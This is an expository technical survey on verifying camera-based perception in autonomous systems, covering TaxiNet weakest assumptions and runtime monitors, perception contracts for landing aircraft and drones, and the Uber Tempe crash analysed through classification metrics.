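Separate tables for bright and dark images do not remove the assumption of independence. Within a bright run, Watson and colleagues still draw every estimate afresh, although a wet patch or a faded stretch of paint can mislead the network for many images in a row. As Mitra and colleagues note, many verification methods treat each image in isolation, and they leave models that follow the sequence of observations to future work. Watson and colleagues themselves recommend taking their high failure probabilities "with a grain of salt", because their models of the aircraft are so coarse. (They also derive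 limits for runs in which the light changes in an unknown order.)

### Wide classes and separate tables

The classes can hide or exaggerate errors. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres left of the line and TaxiNet places it 1.5 metres to the right, the estimate is 3 metres off but counts as correct, because both positions belong to the centre class. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres to the right and TaxiNet reports 1.7 metres, the estimate counts as wrong, although it is only 0.2 metres off.

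The same holds for the aircraft's motion. An aircraft 5 metres from the line and one 7.9 metres from it are in the same class, but a small drift takes only the second off the taxiway. The computed probability may therefore be too high or too low, so it is not a safe upper limit.

A single move in the model can also span many camera images. At 5 metres per second, the speed of the Cessna studied by Katz and colleagues, an aircraft pointing 23 degrees away from the line takes about 1.6 seconds to cross one position class. A camera that takes 10 images a second would take 16 in that time, but the model draws only one estimate for the whole move. This is reasonable if errors persist from image to image. It is too pessimistic if errors are independent, because the correct estimates from most of the 16 images would then correct the occasional wrong one.

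Păsăreanu and colleagues simplify further by keeping separate tables for position and heading. If TaxiNet misjudges position in 20 percent of images and heading in 30 percent, their model multiplies the two rates and predicts that TaxiNet misjudges both in 6 percent. But both estimates come from the same image, so a bad image can make both wrong.

Watson and colleagues count position and heading estimates jointly, and their dark images show why this matters. When the aircraft was left of the line and pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet reported both quantities correctly in 125 images. In 765 images it got both wrong, placing the aircraft on the line with a left heading. A controller that steers back towards the line would turn right in either case, so the two errors cancel. A model with separate tables for position and heading also combines the wrong position with the correct heading more often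 than the network does. The aircraft then appears centred and straight, and the controller does nothing.

Finer classes and joint tables would make the model more realistic, but they need more data. Five position classes and three heading classes form 15 pairs, so Boeing's data set has about 740 images per pair on average. Halving the width of every class gives 60 pairs with about 185 images each, and separate tables for bright and dark conditions would halve that number. Pedestrian detection researchers face the same trade-off when they keep a separate confusion matrix for each range of distances.

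## Aircraft taxiing: deriving the requirement without the network

The failure probabilities for the taxiing aircraft came from 11,108 images, and a new network or a darker taxiway would change them. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analysed the same aircraft without images. They removed the camera and TaxiNet from the model, kept the controller and the aircraft's motion, and let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong. A program then computed which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft within its safety limits. This requirement remains valid in darkness, in glare or under a deliberate attack on the network, because it was derived without assumptions about images.

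The first step was to check the system with perfect estimates, and the aircraft stayed on the taxiway. If it had left the taxiway even then, the controller would have been at fault, and no requirement on the network could have fixed the problem.

### The algorithm on a taxiway with three positions

Suppose an aircraft can be in only three positions, left, centre and right, and starts in the centre. The controller moves the aircraft one position to the right when the network's output is "left", one to the left when the output is "right", and straight ahead when the output is "centre".

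| True position | Network reports "left" | Network reports "centre" | Network reports "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | moves to centre | stays left | leaves the taxiway |
| Centre | moves to right | stays in centre | moves to left |
| Right | leaves the taxiway | stays right | moves to centre |

Păsăreanu and colleagues adapted an algorithm that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002 for ordinary software components. The five-step algorithm treats the system as a finite-state machine with labeled transitions. In each round, the network outputs an estimate, the controller issues a command, and the aircraft's true position changes.

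1. Compose the system with the negated property. The negation of "the aircraft never leaves the taxiway" is a small machine with an error state, which it enters when the aircraft leaves. In the combined machine, any estimate can occur in any position. The program hides the commands, because they pass between the controller and the aircraft and the network has no part in them.
2. Propagate the error backwards. If the aircraft is on the left and the network reports "right", a command to steer left follows, and then an update that puts the aircraft off the taxiway. The network cannot prevent either, so the program marks the states after that estimate as errors too. It stops at the estimate, because the network could have given a different one.
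3. Make the machine deterministic. If the same sequence of labels can lead to several states, the program merges them into one, and the merged state counts as an error if any of its members does. In this example there is nothing to merge, because the labels include the true position.
4. Complete the machine. Some labels can never occur at a given point, such as an update that moves the aircraft from left to right in a single step. The program sends them to an extra state where everything is allowed, so that the requirement does not restrict situations that never arise.
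5. Remove the error state and every transition into it.

The resulting assumption allows the network to output anything when the aircraft is in the centre, anything except "right" when it is on the left, and anything except "left" when it is on the right.

### What "weakest" means

The requirement that the network always report the true position would also make this aircraft safe, but it would reject many networks that are safe too. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that their algorithm produces the weakest assumption A, which means that for every possible perception component N,

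the system with N is safe ⇔ N satisfies A

An assume-guarantee proof needs only the direction from right to left. Engineers can use the other direction to interpret violations. If a network violates the weakest assumption, some run of the model ends in an unsafe state, so the violation is a real fault, though possibly a very rare one. A violation of one of the lane-keeping contracts, which a program fitted to data, may be harmless.

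A network that always reports "centre" also satisfies the weakest assumption, because the aircraft starts in the centre and nothing in the model pushes it away. The same is true of the TaxiNet model, in which the aircraft would be safe even with the camera covered if the network always reported "centred and straight".

### Requirements for single images

For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues use three position classes, each a little over 5 metres wide, and the three heading classes from the earlier analysis. That gives nine possible estimates, and the controller responds to each with one of three commands. A second program uses the error transitions of the machine from step 3 to list, for each true state, the estimates that don't lead to an error.

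| True state | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | any | 9 |
| Left, pointing straight | right, straight | 6 |
| Right, pointing straight | left, straight | 6 |
| Centre, pointing left | right, straight | 6 |
| Centre, pointing right | left, straight | 6 |
| Left, pointing left | right | 3 |
| Right, pointing right | left | 3 |

In the last row, the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right. The acceptable estimates are "right, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right", because each makes the controller turn left. Over all seven states, 39 of the 63 pairs of true state and estimate are acceptable, whereas only seven would pass a test for exact correctness.

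With these local requirements, each labelled image can serve as a unit test, and the images need not form a sequence. The requirements also separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. According to the error rates in the published model, TaxiNet gets both position and heading right in about 31 percent of images, whether the aircraft is on the right and points right or is on the left and points left. But its estimate is acceptable in 74 percent of images in the first case and 97 percent in the second, so the right-hand side is far more dangerous even though accuracy is about the same.

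A network that meets every local requirement also satisfies the weakest assumption, but a network can satisfy the weakest assumption without meeting every local requirement. For example, the network that always outputs "centred and straight" violates the local requirements in the last two rows of the table, but it satisfies the weakest assumption because its aircraft never reaches those states. The stricter local requirements are useful for a real aircraft, since wind or a bad start could put it in those states.

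Păsăreanu and colleagues also propose training the network to meet the local requirements. Training would then penalise only unacceptable estimates, which might leave the network more freedom to avoid such estimates. They leave this to future work, but report that their industrial partner is using the requirements to work out what to demand of the network.

### A monitor that sees only estimates

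The assumption could also serve as a monitor, a program that checks each estimate during operation and stops the aircraft before it acts on a forbidden one. But the assumption refers to the true position, which the aircraft doesn't know. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* states more generally that the designers of any monitor have to establish which variables are observable and how much history to keep.

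Păsăreanu and colleagues solve the problem by hiding the true positions as well as the commands in step 1. The program must then also merge outcomes in step 3. Suppose the aircraft with three positions may start either on the left or in the centre. If the first estimate is "right", an aircraft in the centre moves harmlessly to the left, but one on the left leaves the taxiway. The program merges the two outcomes and forbids "right" as the first estimate because one of them is an error. The monitor therefore stops an aircraft in the centre for a wrong estimate that the full assumption allows.

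If the aircraft may also start on the right, the monitor must also forbid "left", which leaves "centre" as the only allowed estimate. Even a perfect network then trips the monitor when it correctly reports that the aircraft is on the left. If a gust could blow the aircraft off the taxiway from either side, no estimate would be safe. In general, hiding a label either makes the assumption stricter or leaves it unchanged.

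For TaxiNet, hiding the true state makes no difference. The modelled aircraft always starts centred and straight, and each command has exactly one outcome, so the estimates so far determine where the aircraft is. The monitor has seven states, one for each true state in the table above. It works by dead reckoning, computing the aircraft's position from the starting point and the steering since then.

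This also explains why the monitor stays small when Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway more finely. It needs three states per position, one for each heading, minus two that the aircraft cannot reach.

| Position classes | States of controller and aircraft | States of the monitor | Time to compute (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
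| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe with any network, but a poor network trips it often. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often by adding TaxiNet's error rates to the model. They plot the probability of a trip, which approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. With the error rates in the published code, the monitor trips within three estimates in about 15 percent of runs and within ten in about 49 percent. None of these trips are false alarms within the model, since the aircraft would have broken a safety limit on its next move.

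In the 2023 talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu says the system should go to a "safe fail state" when the monitor trips. A taxiing aircraft can do this by braking and waiting for the pilot, but an aircraft about to touch down has no such state.

### Computing the contract of a missing part

Engineers often know what the whole system must achieve and what one part of it does, and want to know what the other part has to do. Both of the known pieces can be written as contracts, each consisting of an assumption about inputs and a guarantee about outputs. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) compares such a contract to a component's datasheet. The requirement on the other part is called the quotient of the two contracts, and *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023)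 presents a tool that computes it for contracts written as linear inequalities.

Suppose a system must keep its output y at or below 2i + 1 for every input i up to 1. The existing part turns i into an intermediate value m and guarantees m ≤ 2i. Pacti computes that the missing part must guarantee y ≤ m + 1 whenever m ≤ 2. The result doesn't involve i, so the team building the missing part needs to know only that part's inputs and outputs. To keep contracts this simple, Pacti may return one stricter than the exact quotient. The contract it returns is always sufficient, though a weaker one might also suffice.

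The contracts can also require a probability. Incer and colleagues consider a car that should stop at a crossing only for pedestrians. At distance d, between 1 and 10, they require it to behave correctly towards a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99·(1 − 0.1d). They compute that the controller achieves at least 1.58·TP − 0.622, where TP is the share of pedestrians that the network detects and must be at least 0.6. Pacti then solves

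1.58·TP − 0.622 ≥ 0.99·(1 − 0.1d)

which gives TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d. At distance 1, the network must detect almost 96 percent of pedestrians. From a distance of about 6.7 onwards, 60 percent is enough. For objects that are not pedestrians, the network only has to be right 30 percent of the time at any distance.

These figures are less certain than the taxiing assumption. Incer and colleagues obtained the controller's formula by running a probabilistic model checker on sampled error rates, so the formula holds only over the range they sampled. The requirement is also weak far from the crossing, where the required probability falls to zero.

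### Contracts written by hand for a motorway car

In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta wrote the contracts for a car's perception and control themselves. Perception must place other cars in the correct lane, with a distance error of at most 2 metres, and must never report that a car ahead is behind. The controller must brake whenever the estimated gap minus those 2 metres is at most the braking distance plus a 1-metre margin. They used a model checker to prove that the car cannot run into a car in front if these contracts and their assumptions about the other cars hold.

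Goyal and colleagues then monitored the contracts in 288 simulated drives with InterFuser, an existing driving network. The car crashed in 62 of them. In the dangerous moments just before a crash, perception violated its contract in 58 cases and control in 52. They divided the control part further and found 45 cases in which it didn't brake although its own planner had computed that the gap was too short, a failure that a better camera network would not have corrected.

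The perception contract was violated in 169 drives, far more than ended in a crash. A handwritten contract is not the weakest one, so some of these violations may never have been dangerous. In three crashes, no part of the car violated its contract. Another car had hit it from behind and dragged it forward. The simulator counted this as a frontal crash, but the formal model did not. The monitors compare estimates with the simulator's ground truth, so they help to debug the car but cannot run in it on the road.

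### What survives retraining

The algorithm that computes the weakest assumption doesn't take the network as input, so retraining TaxiNet doesn't change the assumption, the safety proof, or the monitor. Engineers only have to test the new network against the local requirements and recompute how often it triggers the monitor.

If the new network violates a contract fitted to the old one's errors, engineers have to refit the contract to find out whether the violations are dangerous. If it violates the weakest assumption, they already know the violations are dangerous. A new controller does require a new assumption, which takes less than two minutes to compute even for the largest model in the table.

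Other researchers reuse proofs about the network itself. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) gives conditions under which parts of an old proof still apply after fine-tuning, and in the best case the new proof took 0.16 percent of the original time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the proof for the old network to speed up a complete proof for the new one. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) attaches a certificate for each proven property and retrains the network in a way likely to preserve those properties. All three need a formal property of the network alone, which is hard to state for a camera network.

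### How far the discrete model limits the guarantee

The guarantee is proved for a model aircraft that moves between a few classes, and the number of classes affects the result. With three position classes, a centred aircraft can leave the taxiway after two wrong estimates. With the five classes of the earlier study, leaving takes three wrong estimates, and the chance of breaking either safety limit within three moves is about 2.6 percent instead of 15. Narrower classes do not by themselves make the model more accurate, because the aircraft in the published code moves sideways by one class per step, however narrow the class is. With 101 classes it would take about 50 steps to reach the edge, so engineers who narrow the classes also have to shorten the time step.

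The monitor's dead reckoning depends on the aircraft starting in the centre of the taxiway, as modelled. If the aircraft starts on the right and the first estimate is "left, pointing straight", it steers off the taxiway at once. The monitor doesn't trip, because every first estimate is safe for an aircraft that starts in the centre.

The method also requires estimates in physical units, such as metres and degrees. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) deals with systems in which a network passes its internal representation directly to a planner, so there is often no estimated position that a requirement could refer to. Păsăreanu and colleagues expect that their approach can be extended to models with continuous motion, but Watson and colleagues' later study still uses a finite set of states.

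Modelling continuous motion would matter most near the edge of the taxiway. In the current model, a left turn keeps every aircraft in the class "right, pointing right" on the taxiway, but a real aircraft 7.9 metres from the line and pointing 34 degrees outwards would probably leave the taxiway before it had turned. A model that allowed for this would have no safe estimate in that class or in its mirror image on the left. The network would then have to keep the aircraft out of both classes, so its estimates could never cause a turn while the aircraft is centred and straight. TaxiNet's estimates cause a turn for about a third of the images taken in that state.

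## Aircraft landing: finding the conditions in which the contract holds

The taxiing assumption applies in any light, but an airport can't use it to determine in which light a particular network will satisfy it. In 2023, Li, Yang, Mitra and co-authors searched for a perception contract for an aircraft that lands by camera (a set M(x) of acceptable estimates for each true state x, as in lane keeping), together with a range of lighting in which the perception system conforms to it. The lane-keeping car had three state variables, while the landing aircraft has six and a racing drone in the same study has twelve. The aircraft and the drone both estimate their position in several stages.

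### From runway keypoints to a position

The aircraft's state consists of its three-dimensional position, yaw, pitch and speed. The perception system estimates everything except speed. A U-Net, a type of neural network, finds keypoints on the runway in the camera image. A geometric algorithm, perspective-n-point, then computes the camera's position and orientation from the keypoints' locations in the image and their known positions in the world. Santa Cruz and Shoukry had replaced the landing camera with a geometric model, whereas Li, Yang and colleagues ran actual pose-estimation code on images from a simulator.

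A small error in the keypoints can cause a large error in the estimated position. Suppose a runway is 45 metres wide and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. From 2,300 metres away, the runway is about 20 pixels wide. If the network places one edge a pixel too far out, the distance calculated from the width alone is about 110 metres too short. From 300 metres away, the runway is 150 pixels wide, and the same mistake makes the distance only 2 metres too short. The full algorithm combines several points and should do better, but the example shows why the error limit should vary with the aircraft's position.

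Light affects how well the network finds the keypoints. The researchers varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the angle of the sun to the runway from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6 to 34 degrees). Their nominal condition, in which the aircraft can land safely, is an ambient light of 1.0 and a sun angle of 0. The system always produces the same estimate for a given state and lighting, so any variation in the estimates for one state comes from the light.

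The planned approach starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees. At 10 metres per second, which is slow even for a light aircraft, the approach takes almost four minutes. The safety requirement is that the aircraft stay within a series of boxes along this path that get smaller towards the runway. If it leaves its box, it must break off the landing, which is expensive but much better than continuing.

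### The states to test depend on the contract

Because the aircraft has to move from box to box, the researchers compute a set Reach(t) for each time step t instead of using an invariant like the one for lane keeping. This set contains every state the aircraft could be in at that time if all its estimates satisfied the contract. The landing meets the requirement if Reach(t) lies inside the box R(t) at every step.

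The network only has to conform to the contract in states that the aircraft reaches, but those states depend on the network's estimates, which the contract is supposed to limit. This seems circular, because engineers would need the contract before they could know which states to test it in.

The engineers can avoid the circularity by choosing a large region of states, testing conformance there, and then checking that Reach(t) stays inside it. The proof is the same induction as for the assume-guarantee rule, with Reach(t) replacing the fixed invariant. If the aircraft is in Reach(t), it is in the tested region, so its estimate lies in M(x) and its next state is in Reach(t+1). The argument is not circular because it uses conformance at each step only to bound the state at the next. If Reach(t) extends outside the tested region, the engineers have to test a larger one.

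### Splitting states and removing light conditions

Li, Yang and colleagues call their algorithm DaRePC. It describes M(x) as a ball with centre M_c(x) and radius M_r(x), and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw random states and lighting conditions, render the images and run the perception system on them.
2. Fit M_c, the usual estimate in each state, by ordinary regression.
3. Fit M_r by quantile regression, which finds a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the estimates.
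4. Compute Reach(t) from the permitted starting states.
5. If Reach(t) is always inside R(t), return the contract and the range of lighting. If it is completely outside R(t) at some time, return the starting states and lighting as a counterexample. If it is partly outside, split the starting states into two smaller sets, remove some lighting conditions and repeat from step 1.

Reach(t) may be partly outside the box because the starting states are too spread out, and splitting them helps. It may also be too large because one contract has to cover both good and bad light. The algorithm then removes conditions in which estimates are far from the true state, so the next contract can have smaller balls, but it always keeps the nominal condition.

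The researchers prove that this loop ends with one of the two answers if the system meets or violates the requirement with some margin, and if the contract converges to the network's actual estimates as the range of lighting shrinks. They checked for this convergence on 80,000 images. Each new contract lay inside the previous one, with 71,215 images left after three rounds of removal and 62,638 after six.

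The researchers wanted at least 90 percent conformance, measured to within 1 percentage point at 99.9 percent confidence. This requires about 34,500 images under the statistical bound used for lane keeping, which they rounded up to 40,000. The algorithm needs about half a million images in total if it draws a new sample after each of 12 refinements, as its published steps prescribe.

The bound strictly applies only to a contract fixed before the test images are drawn. Here the same images are used to fit the contract and to measure conformance to it, which makes the result look better than it is. The effect is probably small if the fitted functions are simple, but only a test on new images can show this.

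### Which light the algorithm accepted

The aircraft starts in a region 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. After 12 refinements, the algorithm returned a contract with 92.4 percent conformance. It had removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15.

The accepted range has an irregular shape. With the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, the algorithm rejected ambient light between 0.95 and 1.1, although this is close to the nominal value, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the keypoints. At the same sun angles, the system worked reliably in ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun made up for the dimness. An operator who specified separate ranges for light and sun angle would have to include the glare or exclude some conditions in which the system works.

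The researchers then simulated landings inside and outside the accepted range. They did the same for the drone, which has to fly through a series of gates:

| System and conditions | Simulated runs | Runs that met the requirement | Estimates within the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, accepted light | 30 | 30 | 98.6% |
| Aircraft, removed light | 10 | 2 | – |
| Aircraft, counterexample from a larger starting region | 30 | 0 | – |
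| Drone, accepted fog and light | 20 | 20 | 93.6% |
| Drone, outside the accepted range | 20 | 1 | – |

The two successful landings under lighting conditions that the algorithm had removed show that it can reject conditions in which the aircraft sometimes lands safely. The larger starting region allows heights from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122. For this region, the algorithm split the states five times and narrowed the range of lighting eight times before it found a counterexample. The remaining range always includes the nominal lighting, so bad light alone doesn't explain this failure.

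The 30 landings in accepted light produced about 30,000 new estimates, of which 29,590 satisfied the contract and about 410 violated it, an average of 14 violations per landing. The induction no longer applies after the first violation in a landing, yet 29 of the 30 landings stayed within the computed states and all 30 met the requirement. The controller probably used later estimates to recover from most of the bad ones, as the lane-keeping controller did after a single bad frame, but the proof does not cover this recovery.

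To rely on the proof for a whole landing, engineers would need much higher conformance. A landing with 1,000 independent estimates has a 99 percent chance of no violations only if each estimate conforms with probability 99.999 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 test images with no violations. The 30 successful simulations are also evidence of safety, but at the same confidence level they only rule out failure rates above about 10 percent.

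The researchers required only 70 percent conformance for the drone because its perception is very sensitive. The drone uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about its position, moves them according to the equations of motion and gives more weight to those that match the latest image. Its estimate therefore depends on the path the drone has taken as well as its present state. The researchers sampled their data along the planned path, so engineers would have to test the contract again for a course with sharper turns.

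### A quantity that must keep falling

The boxes are used to check whether the aircraft is in the right place at each step. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead ask whether the aircraft always returns towards its planned path. They use a Lyapunov function V, a number that is small near the path and larger away from it. V behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, which falls until the ball rests at the bottom.

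Let f be the motion that results from a true state and an estimate, with the controller included. The contract must satisfy

∇V(x)·f(x, z) ≤ −W(x) for every estimate z in M(x)

The left side is the rate at which V changes, and W(x) is positive everywhere outside a target region around the path. V therefore decreases until the aircraft reaches this region, for any acceptable estimate from the network.

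A one-dimensional aircraft shows how this condition limits the error. Suppose the aircraft is x metres from the path, the estimate is wrong by e, and the controller moves the aircraft back at speed k(x + e). With V = x²/2, the rate of change is

dV/dt = −k·x·(x + e)

This is negative whenever the estimate places the aircraft on the correct side of the path, so V always falls when the error is smaller than |x|. At 20 metres from the path, the aircraft can tolerate almost 20 metres of error, but on the path it can tolerate none. The target region removes this impossible requirement of zero error, as the relaxed invariant did for lane keeping.

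The same calculation works for the ball-shaped contract. If moving the estimate by a distance r changes the motion by at most L·r, then V keeps falling fast enough as long as

M_r(x) ≤ [−∇V(x)·f(x, M_c(x)) − W(x)] / (L·|∇V(x)|)

The numerator is the rate at which V falls with the usual estimate, minus the required rate. The radius can be larger where the controller corrects the aircraft's deviation strongly. No positive radius works if the usual estimate is so wrong that V already falls too slowly.

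For the full aircraft, Li and colleagues define V as half the squared position error plus terms for the errors in roll, pitch and yaw. In this version the camera estimates only position, because other onboard sensors measure orientation directly. The target region is V ≤ 6.48, or a position error of at most 3.6 metres when the orientation is perfect. They start with a Lyapunov function for a controller with perfect perception and check whether it is still valid when perception only satisfies the contract.

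The DaReLPC algorithm fits the ball as before, but instead of computing reachable states, it divides the region of interest into small cells and uses the tool CROWN to compute an upper limit on dV/dt in each cell. If these limits don't guarantee that V falls everywhere outside the target, the algorithm removes some environmental conditions and fits a new contract. The circularity also takes a simpler form. Because V falls, the aircraft stays within the set of states where V is no higher than its starting value. If this whole set lies in the tested region, the aircraft never reaches an untested state.

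Li and colleagues applied the method to simulated images with the same ranges of light and sun angle as in 2023. They also used Google Earth data for Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with light from 0.6 to 1 and snow from 0 to 0.4. For both data sets, the algorithm found a contract and a range of conditions in which it could show that the aircraft is stable if perception conforms to the contract. The accepted ranges again had irregular shapes. The airport data extend the tests beyond a single simulated runway, but they are not photographs from a landing aircraft.

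Stability does not guarantee that the aircraft reaches the target region before the runway. Li and colleagues require V to fall by at least 0.001 per second outside the target, which guarantees a total fall of only 0.23 over a 230-second approach. If an aircraft starts 20 metres from its path, V is at least 200 and, at the guaranteed rate, would take more than two days to fall to 6.48. The real aircraft probably returns much faster, and the limits that CROWN computes might prove it. Unlike the stability condition, the boxes of the 2023 method include the deadline for reaching the target.

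### Recognising the accepted conditions in flight

An operational design domain found this way is useful only if the aircraft can detect when it is inside that domain. The sun angle is easy to compute from the time, the aircraft's position and the direction of the runway. Ambient light is harder to determine, because a value of 0.95 in the simulator has no obvious equivalent on a light sensor. Engineers would have to calibrate the sensor and leave a margin for its error. If the sensor can be off by 0.05, the rejected band of glare grows from 0.95–1.1 to 0.9–1.15 and includes even more of the light levels near the nominal value.

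The crew cannot use the contract directly as a warning, because checking an estimate against M(x) requires the true state. Mitra and colleagues describe two methods that use information available in flight. Torfah and co-authors describe the operational design domain in Scenic, a language for modelling scenes, and learn a monitor that predicts from measurable variables whether the system is inside that domain. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) instead learn a contract that takes an estimate and returns a set of states that contains the true state with high probability.

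In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combine weather and light monitoring with monitors that reject images unlike the training data and monitors that look for unusual behaviour in the network. They test this combination on runway detection during landing. An unusual image can trigger an alarm even if nobody has specified the condition that made it unusual.

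The known shape of the runway provides another check. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation that looks for disagreement between redundant measurements. The system computes the aircraft's position from the detected keypoints, calculates where the runway's known points should appear from that position, and compares the two sets of points. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fitted both this end and the correctly detected points, so the comparison revealed the error.

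This check needs at least four keypoints. A pose has six unknowns and each keypoint supplies two coordinates, so the system can usually find a pose that fits three keypoints exactly, even if one is wrong. More keypoints don't help if the errors are all consistent with the same wrong pose. For example, if the network marks the corners of an identical parallel runway, those corners fit a wrong position perfectly.

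*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) addresses the errors that such a check misses. In satellite navigation, a protection level is a bound on the undetected position error, with a stated risk that the error exceeds it. The system compares this level with an alert limit, the largest error tolerable for safe operation. A perception contract could supply the alert limit for each part of the approach, because it already specifies which errors the controller can tolerate there.

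### Conditions that nobody parametrised

Suppose an aircraft approaches with an ambient light of 1.0, a sun angle of 0, and water drops on the camera lens. A monitor that measures only light and sun angle reports the nominal condition. But the contract came from images taken through a clean lens, so neither its error limit nor its measured conformance applies. The safety proof is still valid for every estimator that satisfies the contract, but this estimator may no longer satisfy it.

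Li, Yang and colleagues state that their contracts make sense only if the distribution of conditions stays the same in use. Li and colleagues also restrict the 2025 method to environments that a finite number of parameters can describe. Engineers can add parameters for rain, dirt or worn paint, but each one leaves fewer images for each combination of conditions. If they divide each factor into ten bands, 40,000 images give an average of 400 for each combination of two factors and only 4 for each combination of four. Even with 400 images, they can measure conformance only to within about 9 percentage points at the landing study's confidence level.

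Engineers also need a source for the list of factors. *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports that studies of vision-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe their operational design domain in detail. Engineers who want to reuse a system from one of these studies may not know which conditions its data covered.

Engineers could randomly add variation that the contract does not name, for example by putting drops, dirt and tyre marks into the simulated images without measuring them in flight. The contract would then have to allow for larger errors, but its conformance would still be an average over all the images. If a tenth of the images have drops on the lens and the network always fails on those images, conformance can still be 90 percent.

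## Pedestrian detection: which errors matter to the car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second), with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

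| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
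| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The system detected the pedestrian early and tracked her until the crash. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It treated objects of class "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

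The car could still have stopped 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 48 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how abruptly braking could build up, but the car needed only about 42 metres to stop within both limits. The system did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 metres were left and stopping would have taken at least 26. It then suppressed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

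According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures were among the contributing factors. A better perception system was therefore only one of several things that could have prevented the death.

A score that compares each frame with the correct label would not have revealed the discarded positions. Suppose one detector reports "bicycle" in every frame and another alternates between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". If the correct label is "pedestrian", the first scores zero and the second 50 percent. But the first lets the system collect several seconds of positions that show the sideways movement, while the second makes it start again at every frame. (The system might still have ignored the movement, since it expected bicycles to follow their lane.)

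The failure came from how two components interacted. The path predictor worked well only if an object kept its class for a while, and the classifier did not ensure this. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. This makes the path predictor less dependent on stable classes without requiring a more accurate network.

### When a wrong class is harmless

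Some misclassifications do no harm. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, show how to work out which ones matter for a particular controller. They combine a confusion matrix with a model of the car to get a Markov chain, as Păsăreanu and colleagues later did for the taxiing aircraft.

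Their road has 65 cells, and a stretch of pavement next to cell 57 contains a pedestrian, another object or nothing. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. They write such requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of states, in which □ means "at every step". With x for the car's cell and v for its speed, the two main requirements are

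□(pedestrian ⇒ x < 56 or (x = 56 and v = 0))

□(no pedestrian ⇒ not (x = 56 and v = 0))

A third forbids stopping earlier on the road.

The controller acts on the latest reported class. If the detector reports "pedestrian", the car brakes to stop in cell 56. If it reports "object", the car slows to one cell per step and keeps going. If it reports "empty", the car speeds up to its limit. The speed can change by only one unit per step. When a pedestrian is present, the detector reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15.

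Suppose the car starts in cell 1 at a speed of 10. Since 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, it can stop in cell 56 only if it brakes at every one of the ten steps. For the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "object" both make it brake, so either will do. At the tenth step, only "pedestrian" brings it to a halt. The probability that it stops is therefore

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

(The paper prints 0.895, which is ten times too large.)

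Mistaking the pedestrian for an object causes a failure only at the last of the ten steps, while mistaking her for empty pavement causes one at any step. This affects which improvements are worth making. If the developers correct every "object" report to "pedestrian", recall, the share of pedestrians that the detector reports as pedestrians, rises from 67 to 80 percent, but the probability of stopping rises only from 9 to 11 percent. If they instead change every "empty" report to "object", which is still wrong, recall stays at 67 percent, but the probability of stopping rises from 9 to 67 percent.

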